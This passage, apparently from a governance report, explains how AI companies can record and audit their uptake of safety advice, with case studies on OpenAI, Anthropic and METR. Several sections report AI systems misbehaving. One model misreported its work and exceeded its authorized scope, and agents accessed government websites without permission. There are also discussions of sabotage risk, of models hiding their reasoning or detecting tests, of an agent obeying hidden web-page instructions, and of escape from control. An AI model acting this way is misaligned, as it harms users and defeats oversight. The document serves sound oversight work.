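These classes describe the type of change, and their order is only a rough guide to its importance. For example, a good safeguard can matter more than a week's delay. If a launch has several differences, each needs its own line.

The last step is to look for other causes. A new law might have required the change, a large customer might have asked for it, or a competitor's launch might have altered the schedule. Technical problems also often cause delays. For each possible cause, the keeper should ask whether it arose before the final decision and whether it would have led to the same change without the advice.

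The details of a change can help identify its source. If a reviewer asked for a threshold of 475 refusals out of 500 and the company adopted exactly that threshold, the number probably came from the reviewer. A vague change such as "stronger monitoring" could have come from anyone.

Product managers can distort the comparison by asking for more than they want. A manager who would be content with ten countries might propose a worldwide launch, then agree to ten when the safety committee objects. The register would then wrongly show that the committee had narrowed the release. Earlier drafts and budgets can reveal this tactic, since a team that meant to launch worldwide would probably have reserved enough servers to do it.

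Investigating what caused a decision takes much longer than counting implemented recommendations, so a company could limit these investigations to every critical recommendation and a random sample of the others. Someone outside both the safety team and the product team should judge the causes, since each team has a reason to claim credit for a popular decision.

### One launch, four recommendations

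Suppose a company is preparing to release a shopping agent, an AI system that buys things online with a customer's card. The safety committee makes four recommendations on 11 May, and management makes its final decision on 28 May.

| Recommendation | Plan of 4 May | Final decision | Difference | Other causes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a guide to the agent's limits | Publish one at launch | Publish one at launch | None | Already planned |
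| Ask customers to confirm purchases over $50 | No confirmation | Confirm purchases over $50 | Added safeguard | On 18 May, the card network required the same thing |
| Exclude users under 18 | Open to all ages | Adults only | Narrower release | None |
| Delay the launch by four weeks to make the agent resist instructions hidden in web pages | Launch on 1 June | Launch on 15 June | Delay of two weeks | The payment software would not be ready until 8 June |

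The company implemented the first three recommendations in full and the fourth in part. If partial work counts as not implemented, the uptake rate is 75 percent.

The guide to the agent's limits is not evidence of the committee's influence, because the company had already planned it. The confirmation step is harder to judge. The head of product agreed to it on 13 May, five days before the card network's notice, so the advice did change the plan. But the network would have forced the company to add the same step before launch, so the advice did not change the product customers received at launch. If the network had required confirmation only above $200, the committee could take credit for confirmation on purchases between $50 and $200.

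The age limit is the clearest case of influence. The keeper found no legal advice or customer request that would explain it, and the head of product pointed to a committee test in which the agent bought a hunting knife for a 14-year-old. The keeper could still have missed another cause.

The delay counts as a failure in the uptake rate, yet it probably made the launch safer. The payment software caused the first week of the delay, so the advice caused at most the second. Suppose the engineers used that second week to reduce the share of hidden instructions the agent obeyed from 30 to 9 percent. The committee would then have influenced two of the four decisions, including the one where the company didn't fully implement its recommendation.

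### The GPT-4o update that "felt" slightly off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of the warning the company received before the launch.

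OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It considered holding back the update based only on the testers' impressions, but went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

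OpenAI released the update as planned, so the testers' doubts had no visible effect on the decision. By 30 April OpenAI had withdrawn the model, but it did so because of how the model behaved with the public. If a register recorded only the final outcome, readers could wrongly credit the testers with the withdrawal.

The keeper of a register might not have recorded the remarks, since the testers didn't ask anyone to do anything. If the keeper had followed up, the testers might have requested another week of testing or said that the problem was too small to justify a delay. OpenAI didn't report how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them. It also wrote its account after the launch had gone wrong, when a vague warning was likely to look more important than it had at the time.

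The warning may have had more effect on later launches. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them perfectly and its user trials looked good. The public failure was probably the main cause of this change, but the testers' remarks also gave OpenAI a reason to trust its staff's judgment more and to write better tests. A count of advice about the April launch would miss this effect, so the keeper should link a rejected recommendation to any later rule that cites the same problem.

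### What is public about GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI held back a model partly because of deception. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at reporting its work honestly and at staying within its authorized scope. It sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

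The decision differed greatly from the plan. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead, so "cancellation" is a better label for what happened to this model. OpenAI also gave up something valuable, since the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

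Much less is publicly known about the advice. Both Zeff and NPR trace the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, but neither identifies the researchers or makes clear whether they recommended cancelling or only reported the test results. Jain, who explained the decision to the press, could have been an adviser, a decision-maker or only the spokesperson.

Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests another possibility, that OpenAI had set a standard before the tests began. If so, the most influential advice may have come months earlier from whoever persuaded the company to adopt the standard, and the researchers who ran the tests only had to report a failing score. The standard might date back to the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, although nothing public connects the two.

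There were several other pressures on OpenAI that week:

- **Earlier incidents.** According to NPR, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. It would have been hard to defend releasing a model known to overstep its instructions days later.
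- **Politics.** AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and technology companies faced new pressure to answer for the misuse of their models. Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.
- **Product quality.** Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, describes a model that did more than users had asked and did not check back for further directions. Customers who pay for an agent want an accurate account of its work, so a product manager with no interest in safety might also have held the model back.

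A legal requirement seems a less likely cause of the cancellation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and objects to a private company making it. That objection would make little sense if a regulator had ordered it to cancel.

Internal safety testing very probably influenced the decision, because the reasons Jain gave match the two areas in which the model got worse, and the political pressure doesn't explain why OpenAI would cancel this model in particular. The evidence is much weaker that executives took advice they would have preferred to ignore, since they may have read the results and reached the same conclusion as the researchers.

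OpenAI could settle most of this with four dated documents: the last launch plan from before the tests, the test results, whatever the researchers wrote about them, and the decision. The order of the first two matters most. In November 2026, OpenAI listed alignment testing as part of internal deployment, which comes before release to customers. If staff found the problems at that stage, the October plan may have been in doubt well before the press learned of it.

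### METR's two reviews of one report

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, has published something closer to a before-and-after record of advice to Anthropic. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section of the report as it stood, then wrote an updated review accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Both reviews have an appendix on how they differ.

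In its original review, METR found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

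Anthropic could act on some of this advice much faster than the rest. It could correct the miscounted response in a few minutes, and METR's comment would be the obvious explanation for the correction. It could also rewrite the argument to cover a partial speed-up. But getting the larger sample and more detailed answer options METR requested would require a new survey. Any effect of those requests would appear in a later report, and by then Anthropic might have had its own reasons for improving the survey. Comparing the two versions therefore works best for detecting the influence of the advice that was easiest to follow.

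When METR published its reviews, it expected the public report to include the substance of the changes, though not necessarily the same wording. A register would list those changes as accepted by Anthropic but not yet implemented. METR said it would publish a further review if the final version contained other changes that affected its opinion, which is a sensible safeguard against counting promised changes as made.

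None of these changes could affect the decision to release Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already released it. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, but its reasons came from outside the report. They were its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Even if Anthropic followed every suggestion about the text, only the wording would change. The changes can still be worthwhile, because a better survey could give Anthropic an earlier warning about a more capable model and so influence a release decision.

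METR used the same approach for Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR reviewed the version of 11 February and another that it received on 3 March. It recommended investigating more deeply whether the model could disguise harmful reasoning and whether it could tell when it was being tested, which might make its test results misleadingly good. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

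By 3 March, Anthropic had 20 more days of evidence about the model than on 11 February. That evidence, rather than METR's advice, could have caused any change between the two versions, such as a more confident description of the risk. To tell which was responsible, Anthropic would have to record why it made each change.

METR advised readers to use its reviews of the report versions it first received. This is the right choice for measuring influence, because someone who read only a corrected report and its review would not learn of the error or the advice to fix it.

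### Advice that comes before the plan

Experienced safety staff could fairly object that the before-and-after method misses their best work. They might talk a designer out of a dangerous feature over lunch in January, two months before anyone writes a product plan. The keeper would then compare the March plan with the April launch and find no difference. In its guide, GAO similarly advises its auditors to explain early in an audit why a finding matters, so that a key recommendation does not surprise the agency. If the agency fixes the problem at once, the auditors may have nothing left to recommend.

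A company shouldn't discourage early advice just because it is hard to count. Changing a design usually costs less than changing a finished product, and managers are less likely to resist before they have promised customers a launch date. But a safety team that nobody listens to could also claim to influence decisions privately, so the company needs some evidence before it gives the team credit.

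Draft histories are the easiest evidence to collect, because most document systems save old versions automatically. The keeper can list the features dropped between the January and March drafts, then check whether the product team met the safety staff during that time. The timing alone proves little, since the team may have dropped a feature to save money. Drafts also omit ideas that people abandoned before writing them down.

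Interviews can recover some of those ideas. The interviewer should question product managers and safety staff separately. It is better to ask "What did you leave out because you expected the safety team to object?" than "How much influence does the safety team have?", which is likely to get a polite answer. The interviewer should then ask whether the company's lawyers or customers would have objected too. An account is more credible if both sides independently describe the same change, because safety staff have a reason to exaggerate their part, and managers may want to look cooperative or to present a good idea as their own. Memories also fade and change to fit how the launch turned out, so the interviews should take place within a few weeks of the decision.

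A log of early consultations depends less on memory. After a conversation that changes a design, either person could write a line with the date, the names, the original idea and the change, and the other could confirm it. The company shouldn't require a line for every conversation, because product managers may stop asking casual questions if each one creates a record, and that would hurt the company more than better measurement would help it. A log of only the conversations that changed something leaves out early advice that managers ignored, so the company can't use it to calculate an uptake rate and should present it as a list of examples.

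An experiment could detect influence that nobody recorded or remembers. Suppose a company has 20 low-risk products in development and enough safety staff to advise ten of the teams from the start. It could choose the ten by lottery, then ask someone who doesn't know which teams had an adviser to rate the risks in all 20 teams' first written plans. If the advised teams' plans were clearly safer, the early advice probably helped. The company should give every high-risk product an adviser and leave it out of the lottery. The result might not apply to those products, because their managers have more to lose by changing their plans. With only ten teams in each group, the experiment could also easily miss a modest effect.

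## What a board should receive and ask

A director on a board's safety committee may have a few hours each quarter for a register with dozens of open entries. Schuett points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. Executives may tell them what they want to hear. A short report with the same lines every quarter makes it harder to leave out bad news, because directors will notice a missing line.

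### One page a quarter

Here is how an invented company might report to its board's safety committee for the third quarter:

| Line | July to September | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Critical recommendations rejected | No. 88: keep staff from using the new research model until monitoring covers everything it does. The chief technology officer accepted the risk on 14 July, until 31 October. | What has happened since, and what will change on 31 October? |
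| | No. 93: make customers prove they have permission before they clone a voice. The head of product accepted the risk on 2 September, until 30 November. | Who could be hurt, and do they know about the risk? |
| Overdue, by owner | Head of engineering: 5, the oldest 140 days late. Head of security: 3, the oldest 75 days late. Vacant post: 1, 210 days late. | Which of these has the owner started, and who will take the one without an owner? |
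| Closed without verification | 6 of 21, including 2 critical | Who will test the critical ones, and by what date? |
| Launches with advice open or rejected | Research model, internal use from 20 July: no. 88 rejected. Coding agent, 18 August: 3 open, one of them critical and unanswered. Voice model, 9 September: no. 93 rejected. | Did the person who approved the launch know about this advice? |
| Movement | 41 open on 1 July, 28 added, 21 closed as implemented, 4 rejected, 2 withdrawn or overtaken, 42 open on 30 September | Who closed the two that nobody carried out, and why? |
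| Safety reviewers | 14 on 1 July, 11 on 30 September | What did the team not have time to examine? |

Suppose the committee meets on 20 October. The chief technology officer's acceptance of the risk in no. 88 runs out 11 days later, so the company has to finish the monitoring, stop using the model or get someone to sign a new acceptance. The lack of known problems over three months, which the officer may cite, is weak evidence because the monitoring that would have detected them is missing.

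The head of engineering has the most overdue recommendations but owns 22 of the 42 open ones, and 23 percent of those 22 are overdue. The head of security owns four, and three of them (75 percent) are overdue. A director who looked only at the number overdue would mistakenly question the head of engineering first.

The unanswered recommendation about the coding agent may be the most worrying item on the page, because the company launched a product without anyone taking responsibility for the risk. The executives who rejected the other two critical recommendations at least signed their names.

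The committee would learn of that launch nine weeks after it happened. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that major AI models have come out about every 110 days, so a quarterly report will often arrive after the decision it concerns. The company should therefore tell the committee's chair before any launch that would go ahead with critical advice rejected or unanswered. The quarterly page can then show whether anyone skipped that step.

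Along with the page, the board should receive the full text of each critical entry and the uptake rates that the company has committed to reporting. Reading the entries takes some expertise. For no. 88, a director needs to know enough to ask what "everything it does" includes when a model can start copies of itself. OpenAI has added Paul Christiano, who has this expertise, to its board's safety committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that Christiano led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

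### Who keeps the register

The safety team is the obvious candidate to keep the register, since it understands the recommendations and will notice when a manager promises something weaker. But it would be measuring its own success, and it usually reports to the executives whose refusals it would record. The legal department is good at controlling documents, but part of its job is to limit what an opponent could use in court. The board's own staff have the least reason to please executives, but few boards employ anyone who can tell whether a safeguard works.

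That leaves internal audit, a team that checks how well a company manages its risks and reports directly to the board. Schuett places it in the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who build and sell the product. The second line advises and challenges them, which is roughly what a safety team does. Internal audit is the third line, and it tells the board how far to trust what the other two report. Schuett found no public sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit team.

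In a large company, internal audit is probably the best keeper of the register, provided that reviewers can still create entries directly and the board's secretary holds a second copy. Auditors who run the register can't credibly audit it, so an outside firm could check a sample of entries each year. In a company too small for an audit team, the board's secretary could keep the register and hire an outside specialist to verify critical items.

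Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audit team. Employees know the company and can review sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may hesitate to criticize a client that buys its consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favor a mixture, in which a head of audit employed by the company brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can change the arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced team to a largely internal one between 2018 and 2024.

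Information security matters here because a register of unfinished safety work would show a thief which safeguards the company had not built yet. Under the mixed arrangement, the most sensitive entries can stay with the head of audit, while specialists see only what they need for their own check. The board's page can mention that a security recommendation is 75 days late without describing the weakness.

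Schuett warns that executives can also capture an audit team, since they often find informal ways to influence one that is formally independent. They might hint that a harsh finding will hurt someone's career, or take weeks to answer questions. The board can reduce this risk by hiring the head of audit, setting that person's pay and requiring board consent to dismiss them. Safety staff who move into audit should also wait before they check controls they helped design. This will be awkward because Schuett notes that few people know both AI and auditing, and many of them work on the safety team.

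Audits also take up the time of the people being audited. Schuett thinks an audit team would plausibly have found flaws in how OpenAI assessed the risks of GPT-4, which could have added weeks or months to the six months the company spent on safety work before release. Such a delay may be worthwhile. A register should reduce the time wasted on repeated requests for the same documents, because auditors can look up the evidence for a closed entry without interviewing the engineers again.

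Auditing how a company makes decisions costs less than testing its models, and the findings stay valid for longer, but such an audit can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An AI company's auditors should therefore pick some entries each quarter and test the safeguards directly.

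### Private sessions and a protected budget

Some of what a committee needs to know won't be in any register. The safety lead might have dropped a recommendation after talking with the chief executive, or might think the reason given in a signed risk acceptance is false. The lead is unlikely to mention either with the chief executive in the room.

The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of its listed companies to meet periodically with internal auditors, separately from management. A safety committee can do the same with the safety lead at every regular meeting. If the sessions happen only on request, asking for one will look like an accusation.

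The directors could ask which recommendation the safety lead decided not to write down, which launch the lead would have stopped if given sole authority, and what the team would examine with twice the staff. The minutes should record that the session took place and any action the directors requested, but they don't need to attribute each remark. Since the chief executive may have chosen the safety lead for being agreeable, the committee should sometimes meet a more junior reviewer as well.

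Executives can also weaken a safety team by cutting its staff or its access to computing power, without rejecting any of its advice. The company in the example lost three of its 14 reviewers in one quarter, so a smaller backlog next quarter might not mean progress.

A board can protect the team by approving its budget once a year and requiring the committee's consent for any cut. The budget should specify computing power as well as money, because reviewers can't test a large model without processors. The committee should then compare what the team received with what the board approved. The drawbacks are that the company can't move those processors to an urgent product and that the budget could protect a team that does poor work. The board can address poor work when it approves the budget each year.

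### When the register becomes evidence

Company lawyers have a serious objection to keeping these records. Suppose criminals use the voice model to imitate a firm's finance director and steal $3 million. The firm sues and obtains the register, which shows that a reviewer warned about cloned voices in August and that the head of product signed to accept the risk. Without that entry, the company could have argued that nobody foresaw the fraud.

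Employees would notice a case like this. Reviewers might start to put less effort into their warnings or rate a critical problem as moderate, and managers might refuse to sign anything. Schuett expects people to resist internal audit more strongly if they can be personally liable for their mistakes, and a signed risk acceptance makes the signer easy to blame.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and a Delaware court held in *Caremark* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them information about its compliance with the law. The state's supreme court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it.

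Shareholders seldom win these cases, because they must prove bad faith, not just carelessness. But several recent claims have survived early attempts at dismissal. One was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), brought after the ice cream maker Blue Bell sold products contaminated with listeria and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board's minutes contained no sign of regular discussion of food safety, which helped the shareholder's case. After a Delaware court allowed a similar claim over Boeing's 737 MAX to proceed in 2021, the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

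The duty also creates a risk for directors who receive a report and do nothing. In *Clovis Oncology* (2019), a court refused to dismiss a claim that a drug company's board had ignored signs that managers were misreporting trial results. A safety committee that reads about no. 88 should therefore record what it asked for and check at the next meeting that it got an answer.

*Caremark* claims mostly concern breaches of the law, and courts have been reluctant to apply them to ordinary business risks. Much AI safety advice used to concern only business risks, but California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, has changed that for some of it. A large developer that fails to comply with its own published safety framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive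 of AI laws. A reviewer's warning that a launch would break the framework therefore now concerns legal compliance.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Companies sometimes hope it will keep such records out of court, but in *Upjohn* (1981) the US Supreme Court held that it does not protect the underlying facts. If a reviewer emails a test result to the company's lawyer, the email may be privileged, but the opposing party in a lawsuit can still ask what the result was.

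A document the company would have written anyway for business reasons is also hard to keep privileged. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from a security firm. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, partly because the firm would have produced a similar one without any lawsuit. A safety register exists to help managers make decisions, so putting the legal department in charge of it would probably not make it privileged. A company that shows a court its most flattering entries may lose the right to withhold the others.

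Deleting records can be worse for a company than keeping them. In *Epic v. Google*, a 2023 trial over Google's app store, Google had left auto-delete on for employees' chats after it had a duty to preserve evidence. The judge told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case.

On balance, a company that seriously considers its safety advice should want the register. If the head of product rejected no. 93 because tests showed that a watermark would catch most cloned voices, the entry is evidence that the decision was reasoned, even if it turned out badly. A company that rejects advice without good reasons will find the register dangerous, but the board most needs to see those decisions.

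The company can still reduce the harm to candor. Reviewers should state what they tested and what they expect to happen, and leave legal conclusions such as negligence to lawyers. When managers need legal advice about a recommendation, they can get it in a separate memo. The company should choose a retention period before any dispute arises and suspend deletion once a lawsuit looks likely. It can also agree to cover the legal costs of people who sign in good faith. If critical ratings become rarer after a lawsuit, the committee should ask reviewers about it in their next private session.

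### California's internal reporting channel

SB 53 also gives some employees a route to the board that doesn't depend on the register. It requires large frontier developers to let employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" report anonymously within the company. Large frontier developers are those that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Covered employees can report if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules.

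Each month, the developer must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes these updates to the board as the channel's most important feature.

The law makes an exception when an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing. In the codified text reproduced by FindLaw, the duty to share the report then "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". The exception frees the company from having to share the report with the accused person but doesn't forbid sharing it. A company should forbid this in its own rules, because otherwise a chief technology officer could read an employee's complaint about them.

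Many rejected recommendations won't qualify for the channel. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The reviewer who wrote no. 88 might qualify, because an unmonitored research model could escape the company's control. Whoever wrote no. 93 probably wouldn't, because human criminals would be directing the fraud. That person could use the channel only if the launch also broke the transparency rules, for instance by violating the company's own framework.

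LawAI identifies several other gaps. It isn't clear which employees the definition covers, and contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but must have "reasonable cause to believe" the report to get the law's protection against retaliation. A sincere but mistaken employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company of this size, though an employee can also sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

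The committee should receive reports from the anonymous channel separately from the quarterly page, with no reference to register entry numbers. Everyone in the company can see who wrote no. 88, so an anonymous report that repeats its argument could reveal who sent it.

Under a 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, all staff can report possible violations of the policy, with or without giving their names. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it.

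### Who inherits open advice at OpenAI

A reorganization can leave a recommendation without an author or an owner. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

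The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Senior staff now divide responsibility for the work by subject, an arrangement that "is not in dispute", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Nobody appears to have lost a job. It remains unclear whether anyone below Jain still looks at all the risks together.

What happened to the team's unfinished recommendations matters more to a board than whether "disbanded" is the right word. Nothing public shows how many there were or who has them now. Suppose a team like this one had 31 open recommendations, of which 12 concerned cybersecurity, nine biology and chemistry, and four self-improvement. The leaders for those subjects are the obvious people to take over those 25. The other six might concern a consistent way to combine test results, or better isolation of every model under test.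 Each subject leader could reasonably assume that another would handle them.

Before a reorganization takes effect, the keeper of the register should list every open entry that the team wrote or owns. Each entry needs a named successor who agrees in writing to take it. The executive who ordered the change should own any entry that nobody accepts, which gives that executive a reason to find a more suitable owner. The board should then receive the list, with the number of entries before and after the reorganization. If there were 31 entries before and 27 after, someone should be able to explain what happened to the other four.

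New owners who never shared the original author's concern may also close old advice too readily. They could withdraw an entry or mark it as overtaken by events, and nothing in the register would look improper. For the first six months, someone outside the reorganized teams should approve any closure of an inherited entry, after consulting the original author if they still work at the company.

### Anthropic's unused power of review

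Sometimes a board needs a second opinion from outside the company. According to Anthropic (2026), a policy change on 29 April 2026 allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, to request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The first report after that change came out on 14 August, and there were good reasons to want it reviewed. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) described that decision as "genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors, a gap its February report had missed. It found no clearly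 concerning misuse, but concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

Anthropic had also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to review part of the report. Its review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and objected that the company had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that the first two deserved more detail, given more time, but published the report anyway. A register would list those two as accepted but not implemented, and the board should ask about them before the next report.

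The trust had not requested an external review, according to The Next Web. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi (2026), said the same in *Anthropic Risk Report* and thought the trust should at least request one next time. Neither source explains why the trust hadn't, and it may have done so since. The trustees may have been satisfied with a report that disclosed so many of the company's own mistakes. Anthropic's policy also gives them regular briefings and the internal feedback on each report, so they may have heard both sides of the argument over the risk level.

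But the trustees would have heard those arguments from people who work at Anthropic. An outside reviewer could have weighed them independently and read the redacted incident, because the policy allows reviewers' copies to omit only what the law or the company's legal rights require. Anthropic has given similar access before. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The trust can also keep a review private, so it could get a second opinion and still protect secrets.

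The power to request a review may be useful even if nobody uses it, since executives may write a more careful report if they know a review is possible. That effect will fade if they come to expect that the trustees will never request one. The trustees could write down their reasons each time they decide against a review, as an executive would when rejecting a recommendation, and the board could read those reasons alongside the next risk report.

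## What outsiders can find out

Directors can ask to see the register. Journalists, investors and researchers have to piece together what happened from company documents, outside reviews, lawsuits and former employees. Regulators can sometimes demand records, but they need to know which records exist.

The table below ranks the main public sources, from strongest to weakest, by how well they can prove that a company received a specific recommendation and show how it responded.

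| Source | What it can prove | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Court records | What people wrote at the time or said under oath | Covers only disputes that reach court, often years later |
| Published internal reviews | What a company's own reviewers thought, in their words | The company chooses which reviews to publish |
| Outside evaluators' reports | What an outsider asked for and whether the company did it | The company controls access and can redact evidence |
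| System cards and risk reports | Which tests and safeguards the company reports | Advice the company followed is more likely to appear |
| Departing staff | That a disagreement existed, and sometimes what it was about | Advice the company refused is more likely to appear |

This order is a rule of thumb. A resignation letter that quotes a dated memo can prove more than vague testimony.

Court records are the most reliable source for outsiders because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers can question witnesses. Mira Murati's testimony about a model that supposedly didn't need a safety review became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. But nobody chose that episode to represent OpenAI's decisions in general, and people tend to sue when relationships have broken down.

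Outside evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. When METR assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. It acknowledged that needing good working relationships with the companies had affected these choices.

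In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is good for public safety, since attackers could exploit an unfixed weakness. But it also means that advice a company can follow in a few weeks will often look like a success by the time anyone reads about it.

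A company writes system cards and risk reports to explain why a model is safe enough to use, so it usually has more reason to report advice it followed than advice it refused. OpenAI's gpt-oss count was unusual because it included recommendations the company had refused.

### Anthropic's published internal review

In October 2025, Anthropic published a critique of its own risk report by its own staff, which outsiders seldom see from any company. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* whether the company's models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and METR wrote a separate review. Both teams saw evidence that wasn't in the report.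 They agreed with the report's conclusion but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements, but published without waiting for a consensus. Anthropic released the report and the reviews together, so outsiders can compare the criticism with the text it was about. Most company documents don't come this close to a register that pairs recommendations with responses.

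An uptake rate calculated from the published reviews would still be misleading, because the report went through several rounds of revision with both teams. If the authors accepted a criticism in the first round, the reviewers had no reason to repeat it in the final version, while a criticism the authors resisted would probably still be there. Counting the remaining concerns would therefore make Anthropic look less responsive than it was, the opposite of the usual bias in company documents.

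The authors also reported that the exercise "supported changes" to Anthropic's practices, including training meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. "Supported" could mean that the reviewers prompted the changes or gave Anthropic another reason for changes it had already planned. The reviews can't show how Anthropic treats advice against a launch, because it had already released Opus 4.

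Anthropic may also have found these reviews easy to publish because both agreed with its conclusion. In August 2026 it published sharper criticism of a risk report, but the criticism came from one of its own models.

### What people report when they leave

David Robinson was in a good position to know how OpenAI treats safety advice. He worked there for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

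On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published Robinson's essay explaining the decision to resign from OpenAI. Robinson argued that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's central objection that OpenAI's method of finding problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". Robinson wanted precautions closer to those at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

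These criticisms can't go into a register as they stand, because none of them specifies what was requested, who was asked or how they replied. Even if Robinson is right about the culture, readers still can't tell whether OpenAI's leadership rejected its advisers' recommendations on all 12 launches or on none.

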